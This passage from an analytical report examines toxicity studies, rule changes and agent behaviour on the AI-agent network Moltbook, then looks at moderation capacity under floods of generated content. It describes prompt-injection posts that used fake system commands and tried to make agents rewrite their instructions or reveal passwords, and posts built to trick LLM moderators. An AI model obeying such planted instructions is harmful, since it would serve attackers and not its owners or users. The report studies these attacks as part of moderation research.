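| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January–13 February | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

The first two totals are nearly the same, but this seems to be a coincidence, because the toxic share differs almost threefold. A single burst of spam may explain much of the difference. On 31 January, two accounts that one person probably controlled posted 5,295 copies of a message that asked for upvotes and ended "No more humans". They posted 4,999 of them in one minute, at 16:06. Jiang and colleagues found a cluster of 4,535 near-identical posts from one agent, and the harmful share of posts in their data peaked at 67% around 16:00 that day.

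If that cluster is the same burst, and their classifier labelled it harmful, leaving it out would cut the harmful share in their data from 18.6% to 9.3%. One person with a script would then account for about half of the harmful posts in the site's first days. The burst matters less in *When Agents Talk*, which covers five times as many posts. If both studies had counted the same toxic posts in January, only about 2% of February's posts would have been toxic.

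The third study's higher total is probably due largely to how it assigned labels. Zerhoudi and colleagues started from the labels on Jiang's 44,376 posts. People labelled only 381 of those posts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the rest after matching the human labels on 91.9% of the 381. Zerhoudi and colleagues incorrectly describe the labels as the work of two human experts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues then used software to turn each new item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They represented each category by 20 reference points and gave each item the category of the nearest point. The safe category had 32,399 examples and the malicious category had 633, but both got 20 points. This kind of method doesn't adjust for how rare malicious posts are, so it's likely to label too many posts as malicious.

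The results for politics suggest that this happened. Jiang and colleagues rated 39.7% of political posts safe, while Zerhoudi and colleagues rated only 0.22% of political items safe, or about 17 of 7,642. Agents can't have become that much more hostile in five weeks. The paper's breakdown by topic also doesn't match its totals. It implies about 53,000 toxic items rather than 78,110, and about 241,000 malicious ones rather than 179,136.

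The 1.5% for malicious posts in *When Agents Talk* is the most reliable of these figures because a security expert checked the posts the classifier flagged. The figure for manipulative posts is less reliable because, according to the study, the classifier may have flagged too many.

Many of the malicious posts were prompt injections, which contain instructions written in the hope that an agent will read them and carry them out. This kind of abuse hardly exists among people. Some posts were meant to make agents download a file that would change their permanent instructions, and others to make them reveal passwords. One series of 1,884 posts opened with a cheerful greeting and contained fake system commands to upvote and follow the author. The study didn't measure how many agents complied.

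### Why these figures say little about hate speech

The 3.1% of items on Moltbook that were toxic and the 0.29% of Twitter posts that were hateful in September 2022 measure different things, so they don't show that agents are ten times as hateful as people. The Twitter figure, from Tonneau and colleagues, leaves out insults that don't target a protected group, whereas the toxic category on Moltbook includes them. None of the three Moltbook studies reports hate speech separately. Much of the hostility on Moltbook is also aimed at humans in general, whom no platform's hate speech rule treats as a protected group.

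False positives could also inflate the 3.1% figure for Moltbook. If the automatic labeling marked 3% of harmless items as toxic, those errors alone would account for nearly all of it.

The shares are also a poor guide to how a typical agent behaves. Ten of the 30,528 accounts in Zerhoudi's data produced 20.5% of the harmful items. A scripted account can post thousands of times a day, so the harmful share of all posts depends mostly on what the few busiest accounts post.

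### How much of it came from people?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and call for the end of humanity. Li argues that people were behind most of this, and bases the argument mainly on timing. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post will do so at odd times. Li measured this for each account as

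**irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap**

Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. In a version of the paper dated five days earlier, Li reported 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced, using fewer days of data and a lower minimum number of posts.

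Irregular timing has other causes besides human involvement. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, but the calculation includes the 44-hour shutdown as one of its 20 gaps, its irregularity is about 1.5 and it counts as human-influenced although nobody intervened. The change from checks every few hours to checks every 30 minutes would also make an agent look irregular, even if it followed its schedule exactly. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead took irregular timing as a sign of automation. They found it in 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting accounts, which posted in rapid bursts.

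Li's other evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier version, the timing measure agreed with signs of human involvement in what accounts posted and who owned them. In the later version, it has no significant relationship with either. Li then relies on the shutdown, but reports in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that autonomous ones did.

Li also traced six popular themes to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six accounts by timing. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

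There is better evidence that people drove some of the most famous posts. Users exploited the unsecured database to stage several of them, including one in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*. Li cites an investigation in which Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced some widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that didn't exist.

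Operators also ran groups of accounts together. Li found four accounts that posted 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February, and often commented on the same post within seconds. Li estimates that these made up 32% of all comments. The true share must be much smaller, because Zerhoudi's larger collection contains 2.2 million comments from a single day that week.

Somebody who wants a hundred agents can open a hundred X accounts and link one agent to each, so Moltbook's check on owners is only as strong as X's account controls. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that there were no bot farms from the fact that almost every linked X account had just one agent, but a bot farm set up this way would show the same pattern. Of the linked accounts, 71% had no profile text and only the default picture, and the median account had no followers.

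### Six rule changes

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to date six changes. They compared the week before each change with the week after, or with the following four days for the last change.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day per agent, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
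| 8 February | Caps on new agents for 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose by 160%, and the spam share by 87% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with an instruction not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell by 48% |

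These effects are large, but the site had no control group, and its activity varied greatly from week to week for reasons unrelated to the rules.

**Caps on new agents.** The 88% fall was almost entirely in comments. New agents averaged 3.78 posts on their first day before the caps and 3.57 after, still above the supposed maximum of 3. Their comments seem to have fallen from about 29 each to fewer than one, much further than a cap of 20 would suggest. Comments across the whole site also fell, from 2.2 million on one day in the week before the caps to fewer than 10,000 a day a few days after them. The caps didn't apply to older agents, so something else must have ended most of the commenting, and it would have reduced new agents' comments too.

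The cryptocurrency ban shouldn't have affected posts on other subjects, so those posts can serve as a comparison within the main forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that cryptocurrency posts fell from 40.5% to 35.7% of the forum's posts. We can use these shares to estimate how posts on other subjects changed.

| Posts per day in the main forum | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
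| Cryptocurrency | 24,055 | 4,167 | −83% |
| Everything else | about 35,300 | about 7,500 | −79% |

If cryptocurrency posts had fallen only as much as the others, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual number was 18% lower, which is a much better estimate of the ban's effect than 83%. Agents across the site wrote up to 148,897 posts a day during a surge in the week before the ban, so posts would probably have fallen steeply under any rules. The cryptocurrency share of the forum later dropped to 15%, then rose to 53% after the changes of 25 February.

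To publish a post, an agent has to solve a short arithmetic problem hidden in garbled text. Language models can do this easily, so the puzzle mainly stops simple scripts. *When Agents Talk* points out that a person can also solve it, or have a language model do so.

Zerhoudi and colleagues judge the puzzle a failure because posts and spam surged when Moltbook introduced it. But Moltbook loosened its rules on following at the same time, so the surge may be unrelated to the puzzle. The timing is also uncertain, because *When Agents Talk* dates the puzzle to early February, and in Zerhoudi's data most posts from the week before 25 February had already passed a check.

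The puzzle may have hidden most of the surge from readers, if posts that failed the check stayed hidden as they were meant to under the rule. Posts rose from 12,176 a day to 31,629, but the share that passed fell from 60.3% to 27.6%. The number that passed therefore rose only 19%, from about 7,300 a day to about 8,700. Nobody has reported how much of the spam passed.

A new checklist told the agents to post less, and the number of posts roughly halved around 1 March, from 33,868 a day to 17,616. It is unclear whether the instruction caused the drop. Posting was still higher than before a surge in late February, which may have been fading. The checklist also changed the order of the agents' tasks and loosened the rules on following again. Zerhoudi and colleagues know only that the new version was in place by 5 March, when the Internet Archive saved a copy.

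### Do hard limits work better than instructions?

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that "hard constraints work" and "soft guidance does not". They use "soft guidance" to mean advice in a reference file, such as to upvote good posts or welcome newcomers. This advice had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

The six changes don't support such a clean division. The comment limit of 31 January was a hard limit, but it had no visible effect. On 5 February, the four accounts that Li identified posted an average of nearly 30,000 comments each, about 300 times the daily limit, so the site can't have been enforcing it. The cryptocurrency ban, which the researchers call a filter, was a sentence in skill.md. The change with the clearest effect on the number of posts was also a plain-English instruction, in the checklist, yet they classify it as a hard constraint. If instructions are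 classified as hard or soft by whether posts fell afterwards, no result could contradict the conclusion.

Putting advice in the checklist didn't reliably work either. The March version made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The March version also added an instruction to upvote anything the agent enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. Four days may be too short a period to judge by, because the newest posts had less time to collect votes and replies.

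It is more useful to distinguish rules that the site's server enforces from rules that agents are only asked to follow. The server can refuse any comment after an agent's hundredth, or keep a post hidden until its author solves a puzzle, whatever the agent's owner wants. A written rule works only if the agent reads it and its owner hasn't given it conflicting orders. The evidence is consistent with server-enforced rules working better, but it is too weak to prove that they do.

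Moltbook could easily test how its instructions affect agents' behavior. Agents download the instructions from its server, so it could send a randomly chosen half of them a different version of the file and compare the two groups for a month. Platforms with human users can't change their users' goals this precisely. The published studies of Moltbook include no such trial.

### What makes one agent behave differently from another?

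*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on Moltbook. The researchers, who were outsiders to the site, ran 13 of their own agents on it for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default settings. Four had different personalities, which an owner sets in a file called SOUL.md. Four used different language models, and four had different operating rules about memory and how freely they could act.

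| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 |
| Personality | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 |
| Language model | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 |

Personality made by far the biggest difference. An agent instructed in its file to speak rarely averaged nine words, and one instructed to argue disagreed three times as often as the default agent. Nothing enforced these instructions, so the results are evidence against the idea that agents ignore soft guidance.

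The operating rules are more relevant to moderation, because two of the four rewritten versions required the agent to check each action for accuracy and safety before taking it. The agents with that requirement disagreed about as often as the two without it. All four disagreed less than the default agent, so something else in the rewritten rules probably reduced disagreement.

The study ran only one agent per setting, so the smaller differences could be chance. Running several identical agents would have shown how much agents vary under the same setting. The study also measured style rather than abuse, so it can't show whether a hostile personality file would produce hate speech. That would depend partly on the language model, since some refuse to write it.

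What an agent posts seems to depend more on its owner's instructions than on other agents' reactions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that feedback and conversations with other agents hardly changed what agents on Moltbook wrote. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a contrary finding, that agents shift towards the kind of content that gets upvotes. Both could be true of different agents, since an agent can learn from a vote only if it records the result and reads it at the next session. Most comments on Moltbook get no votes. Disapproval from other users sometimes restrains abuse among people, but it is unlikely to do so on a site like this.

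Wilson and colleagues also replaced the site's checklist with their own so that all 13 agents would follow the same steps. Any owner can do this. Someone who sets up an agent to harass people or advertise a coin can delete all of Moltbook's instructions except those on how to post, and the site's edits to its own file then won't affect that agent.

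## What does a flood of generated content do to moderation where people and machines share a platform?

Moltbook is unusual because almost everything on it comes from agents. On most platforms, both people and machines post, and many people use language models to write their own posts. A flood of generated content can weaken moderation there even if none of it is hateful, because reviewers have more to search through. The damage depends partly on how much content is generated, and estimates of that vary widely.

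### How much content is generated?

The most careful estimate of how much content is AI-generated covers the open web rather than social networks. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from a public archive and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. If people mostly visit well-known sites, AI text makes up a smaller share of what they read than of the web as a whole.

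LinkedIn probably has more AI-generated content than most social networks. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an AI-detection firm's estimate that more than 40% of LinkedIn's long posts are generated. The estimate excludes short posts, which detectors can't classify reliably.

AI doesn't seem to have made individual people post vastly more on LinkedIn. Wu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 44,936 authors' posting histories. Authors who increased their use of AI posted 10.7% more often in the second half. But those who reduced their use also posted 4.5% more often, and those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often, so AI can't be the only reason for these changes. Even a 10.7% increase per person wouldn't amount to a flood, which would take software that posts by itself or many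 new accounts.

Estimates for Reddit are much lower. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on nine million long comments posted in 51 popular forums between 2022 and 2024. Generated comments were rare overall, but their monthly share reached 6.3% on r/askscience and 8.5% on r/teenagers. On r/politics it never exceeded 1.3%. Their strict cutoff presumably missed some generated comments. The detector may also have flagged human comments on r/teenagers, where the share was high throughout the period, apparently even in the months before ChatGPT came out.

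*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts and comments from 2024–25 looked no more machine-written than those from 2021–22. This is weak evidence for comments, because one of the study's detectors was much less accurate on comments from a newer model. Given a generated comment and a human one, it rated the generated comment as more likely to be machine-written 94% of the time when GPT-4o had written it, but only 70% of the time when the newer GLM-5.2 had. Guessing would get 50%. Reddit could therefore have many more generated comments than these studies found.

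Uploads can also grow a lot without much change in what people see or hear. According to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, so real people listened to even less of this music than the share suggests.

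Deezer's moderation is probably one reason for the small audience, because the company detects generated tracks and stops recommending them. Even so, many people have generated music in their playlists without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users didn't think their playlists contained any fully generated music, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people had some.

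*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that AI tools produce between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos a year. Only about 133 million of these come from the paper's own measurements, and the rest come from companies' published counts. The estimate doesn't show how many of the videos people post.

### When the number of reviewers stays the same

The effect of a flood on reviewers is easier to calculate than the size of the flood. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 0.3% are hateful, and a classifier ranks every post. Suppose also that, as in the Twitter audit, half of the hateful posts are among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A team that reads those 32,000 posts finds 1,500 of the 3,000 hateful ones.

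Now suppose that generated content increases the number of posts fivefold, and that the classifier scores generated posts much as it scores human ones.

| | Before the flood | Five times as many posts, same mix | Five times as many posts, all the added ones harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Hateful posts per day | 3,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Prevalence, as a share of posts | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
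| Reviews needed to find half of the hateful posts | 32,000 | 160,000 | about 154,000 |
| Share of hateful posts found with 32,000 reviews | 50% | 10% to 50% | 10% to 50% |

A flood of only harmless posts creates nearly as much review work as a mixture of harmless and hateful ones. The classifier scores about 3% of harmless posts high enough for review, so four million more of them add about 122,000 to the review queue. The team would then have to read 154,000 posts to find the same 1,500 hateful ones.

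If the team still reads only 32,000 posts, it sees only the top of the list. It would find 10% of the hateful posts if they were spread evenly through the high-scoring pile, and more if the classifier ranked most of them near the top.

A flood of generated content has the same effect as loosening moderation, even if the rules and the number of reviewers stay the same. Hateful posts stay up longer, and fewer of their authors get a warning, which weakens deterrence. Users can't easily tell whether a platform has laid off four-fifths of its reviewers or has five times as much content to review.

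The platform's statistics could improve at the same time. If all the added posts are harmless, the company can report that the prevalence of hate speech has fallen by 80%, even though people post as much of it as before and the company removes less. Someone who scrolls through a random selection of posts benefits, because fewer of them are hateful, but a person who was getting 50 hateful replies a day still gets 50.

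The lost reviews matter most on a platform that used to remove a lot of hateful posts. Twitter probably removed less than a tenth of them before its rules changed, so a flood there would do more harm by adding hateful posts than by distracting reviewers. A flood of bland advertising would mostly get low scores and take up none of the reviewers' time, whereas angry posts about immigration would fill the top of their list.

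### Wikipedia without its bot

Wikipedia provides a real case close to this calculation. ClueBot NG, a program that automatically reverses vandalism on the English-language site, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments. They found that people and other programs eventually did the bot's work, but took almost twice as long to reverse bad edits.

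A delay matters even if moderators eventually catch everything, because

**bad edits visible at any moment = bad edits per hour × average hours before someone reverses them**

If vandals make 100 bad edits an hour, 50 are visible to readers at any moment when each lasts half an hour, and 100 when each lasts an hour.

Like a bot outage, a flood of generated content leaves less reviewing capacity for each edit, though it does so by adding edits rather than by cutting capacity. The effects of the outages probably understate those of a long flood, since volunteers can work harder for a week more easily than for a year. The outages also can't show how a flood would affect deterrence, because most vandals presumably didn't know the bot was down.

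The English Wikipedia has fewer administrators to deal with a flood of generated content than it had in 2011. It had almost 1,800 then and has slightly more than 800 today, while the number of articles has passed seven million. These figures come from *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers*, an article republished by Techdirt and written by Ryan McGrady, a researcher who studied 20 million blocks made on the site over two decades. McGrady describes an influx of low-quality generated text as a new problem for the site.

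Administrators have coped partly by becoming stricter. They use bots to block proxies, services that hide a user's location, before anyone has misused them. Blocks last longer on average, and administrators more often give a vague reason such as "disruption". McGrady thinks these habits save time but drive away newcomers. The number of administrators was falling long before ChatGPT, so the figures are evidence of strain but don't prove that AI caused it.

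Wikipedia's editors have also made generated articles quicker to delete. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to skip the usual week of discussion if an article contains plain signs that nobody checked it, such as references to books that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover reply to its user. The rule is sensible given moderators' limited capacity, because an administrator can spot such signs in a minute and doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote the article, but it misses generated articles if people remove those signs before posting.

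### Reddit's volunteers

Most moderators on Reddit are volunteers too, and each forum decides for itself whether to allow generated content. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of forums that restrict it. The moderators had some success when they explained to members why they objected to AI. Enforcing the rules was harder, because they had to rely on slow and unreliable ways of guessing whether a machine had written something.

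Moderators can miss large numbers of AI-written comments, as happened in a well-known case on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there that posted more than 1,700 comments. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum required people to disclose AI-written comments, but its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025. Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts itself.

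The accounts posted about 14 comments a day between them, far too few to overload the moderators. More reviewers wouldn't have solved the problem, because nothing in the comments gave the accounts away.

Asking ordinary users to spot generated content may not help for long either. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a forum where people vote on whether images and videos are real. On average, members could tell real items from generated ones. But their odds of mistaking a real item for a generated one rose about 16% a month, while their accuracy on generated items improved at a similar rate. They seem to have become more suspicious of everything rather than better at telling the difference.

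Reactive enforcement depends on users' reports, so if people start reporting human posts because they look machine-written, reviewers will have more reports to read.

### arXiv's limit on papers

A platform can limit submissions instead of reviewing more of them. arXiv, a free site where scientists post papers before formal review, limited each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. It called the limit a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

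Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, Times Higher Education reported. Doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month, so October's 4.4% rise shows no sign of a slowdown. There might have been even more papers without the cap, but we can't tell from a single month with no comparison group.

A cap works well against a few accounts that post constantly, such as the four that flooded Moltbook with comments. It does much less when thousands of people each submit one more paper than they used to, and a team of scientists can get around it by taking turns submitting.

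arXiv can at least delay a paper without much harm to its readers. A social network that made everyone wait, or limited people to two posts a month, would lose its users. It could apply strict limits only to new accounts, but those limits wouldn't affect established users who start posting generated text.

### AI as the moderator

There is a good argument that AI will solve the capacity problem it creates, because software can read every post and costs less than people do. At illustrative prices, a reviewer costs $20 an hour and checks 100 posts in that time, while a language model reads a post for a tenth of a cent. In the example with five million posts, the model could read them all for $5,000 a day. Paying people to read just the 160,000 with the highest scores would cost $32,000 a day.

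The model could screen those 160,000 posts, discard the ones it classifies as harmless, and leave the final decision on the rest to people. If it correctly discarded 85% of the harmless posts and wrongly discarded 10% of the hateful ones, about 29,600 would remain. The original team could read all of them and would find 6,750 of the 15,000 hateful posts, or 45%, almost as large a share as before the flood.

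A model may not be able to do this, because these are the harmless posts that look most like hate speech. When Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, it flagged too many harmless tweets, although its instructions defined hate too broadly. Even a model that discarded only half of the harmless posts would save the reviewers a lot of reading.

Experts in the workshops run by Kelley and colleagues also hoped that AI would improve moderators' wellbeing. The digital rights group EFF makes a similar argument, but notes that the people who train the models must look at disturbing material too.

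### Meta's automated bans

Meta offers the largest real-world test of AI moderation so far. In March 2026 it said it would give AI more power to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Meta says the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes and catch 10% more violations than human staff.

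If those figures are right, the tools are better than people on both measures, which is impressive because stricter enforcement usually produces more mistakes. But the figures are averages from Meta, which made the tools, and they don't show how Meta defined a mistake or whether the tools do equally well in every language.

The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. If the 13% drop is in mistakes per decision, the total would rise once Meta made 15% more decisions. With five times as many decisions, it would make more than four times as many mistakes. Many of those would affect bots without harming anyone, so the most useful figure would be the number of real people who wrongly lose an account.

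There is no reliable count of such people. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, but this doesn't show how many bans were wrong. The New York Times asked Meta about five accounts, and the company replied that its older tools had banned all of them, so they are weak evidence of whether the new tools are better or worse.

These cases do show how appeals can go wrong. Camille Hanson's English-teaching business in Portugal, which had nearly a million followers, lost its accounts for supposed fraud. Meta rejected the appeal a week later and allowed no further review. Athenia Rodney lost a community group's accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers had taken them over. A classifier could correctly identify what an account posted and still be wrong about who was responsible. An appeal helps only if the reviewer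 has information the first system lacked, so a second model looking at the same posts may repeat the mistake.

Involving people doesn't guarantee a fair or quick result either. In a June 2026 decision, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban on a user but criticised the company for not promptly reviewing two credible threats against a journalist. The Board also said delays had denied the user chances to correct his behaviour. AI could help with both failures by speeding up review.

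Automated moderation works less well in some languages than in others. According to leaked documents cited by EFF, Meta's software for detecting terrorist material wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. That software is several years old, and current language models are probably better. But EFF also cites a 2025 report that found inconsistent and inaccurate training data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few people who speak them. A flood of generated content in one of these languages would be harder for both people and software to handle.

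AI moderators also give attackers a new target. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which a platform writes its rules as instructions to a language model. A moderator can change such a system by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. But the developer's own instructions to the model take priority over the platform's, and a post can contain text meant to trick the model into approving the post. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

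Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. That is a good reason to make companies answerable for their software and to let users appeal to a person, but it doesn't mean people must make every decision, especially when posts would go unreviewed without AI. The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how often these systems fail.

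### What platforms require

Most platforms have rules for generated content, but few of the rules limit its volume. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds said explicitly how they govern such content. The researchers found six kinds of measure:

- applying the existing content rules to it;
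- labelling it;
- banning or restricting some of it with rules specific to AI;
- limiting how people can earn money from it;
- adding safeguards to the platform's own AI tools;
- helping users to understand it or control how much of it they see.

The most common policies were applying existing rules to generated content and requiring disclosure. Fewer platforms limited payments, although payments are one reason people produce generated content in bulk. A written policy doesn't show what a platform enforces, and some of these policies have changed since mid-2025.

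In October 2022, a few months after image generators became widely available, the Japanese art site Pixiv began asking artists to mark generated works and letting viewers filter them out. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI-Generated Content on Social Media*, analysed 15.2 million Pixiv posts, of which 2.4 million, or about 16%, were AI-generated. A filter lets people avoid such images without a ban, but it works only if artists label their images honestly, and it doesn't reduce the number that moderators have to check for illegal material.

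### Do labels work?

A platform can also add labels automatically. Many AI tools attach hidden signals to their output, in the file's data or as an invisible watermark. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether platforms use these signals. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular tools and uploaded them in September 2026.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled within 24 hours | What creators themselves have to label |
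|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Realistic video and audio, but not images |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Realistic scenes or people |
| X | 7 of 17 | Nothing |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Realistic content |

Platforms labelled 61% of the uploads overall. This was an easy test, because 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could detect, and the researchers hadn't tried to remove them. TikTok and YouTube failed to label a video from OpenAI with several such signals. Most platforms also stripped some signals from the files, so a person who downloads a video and posts it elsewhere can unintentionally make it harder to recognise as AI-generated.

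Labelling was worse for content already on the platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for subjects such as wars, floods and elections, and examined 400 of the posts they found. They identified 43 deepfakes (realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic), and only 14 carried a label. With so few cases, the true share of deepfakes labelled could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted only fakes they could recognise, so they can't say how often platforms label the most convincing ones.

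Labelling has improved, though. Instagram labelled 14% of uploads in an earlier test by other researchers and 82% in this one, although the two tests used different files. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in what their AI systems generate, with four extra months for systems already on the market. Platforms should therefore have more marks to detect, except in content from people who remove them or use tools whose makers ignore the law.

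Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling only some generated posts made people more likely to believe misleading ones without a label. If only a third of deepfakes carry a label, people could be more likely to believe the other two-thirds.

Creators also have a reason not to label their own posts, because using AI may increase engagement while disclosing it may reduce engagement. Wu and colleagues scored LinkedIn posts from 0 for no AI to 1 for heavy use. They found that an author's posts received 1.5% more engagement for each 0.1 increase in the score, or about 16% more over the whole scale. Post length explains most of the difference, so readers probably aren't rewarding the use of AI itself. Wu and colleagues also cite research on TikTok in which AI labels reduced engagement.

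Labels do little about hate speech, because a label only shows where a video came from, and reviewers still have to decide whether it attacks a protected group. If platforms ranked all labelled content lower, fewer people would see generated abuse, but fewer would also see harmless work by people who disclosed that they used AI.

### Checking that a user is a person

A platform can check who is posting instead of examining each post. "Proof of personhood" schemes let someone show that they are a unique human being, ideally without revealing their name. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. No large platform appears to have published a controlled trial of whether these checks reduce bots or hate speech, so the case for them is mostly theoretical.

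A check tied to a person's body should work best against operators with thousands of accounts, who would need to recruit or pay a different person to verify each one. People could still rent out their verified accounts, but the check would be harder to get around than Moltbook's, which relied on X accounts.

The check can't show who writes the posts. Many of the people posting generated text on LinkedIn are presumably real professionals using their own names, and they would pass. Small, careful operations could pass too. A single verified person could have posted the Zurich experiment's 14 comments a day from one account, although claiming so many different identities would have been harder.

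Identity checks also exclude some people who have good reasons to avoid them, such as dissidents and people asking about an illness. A platform could make the checks optional and limit how much unverified accounts can post. This would protect reviewers from the largest floods and still let people speak anonymously, but anyone who wanted to post often would have to give up some privacy.
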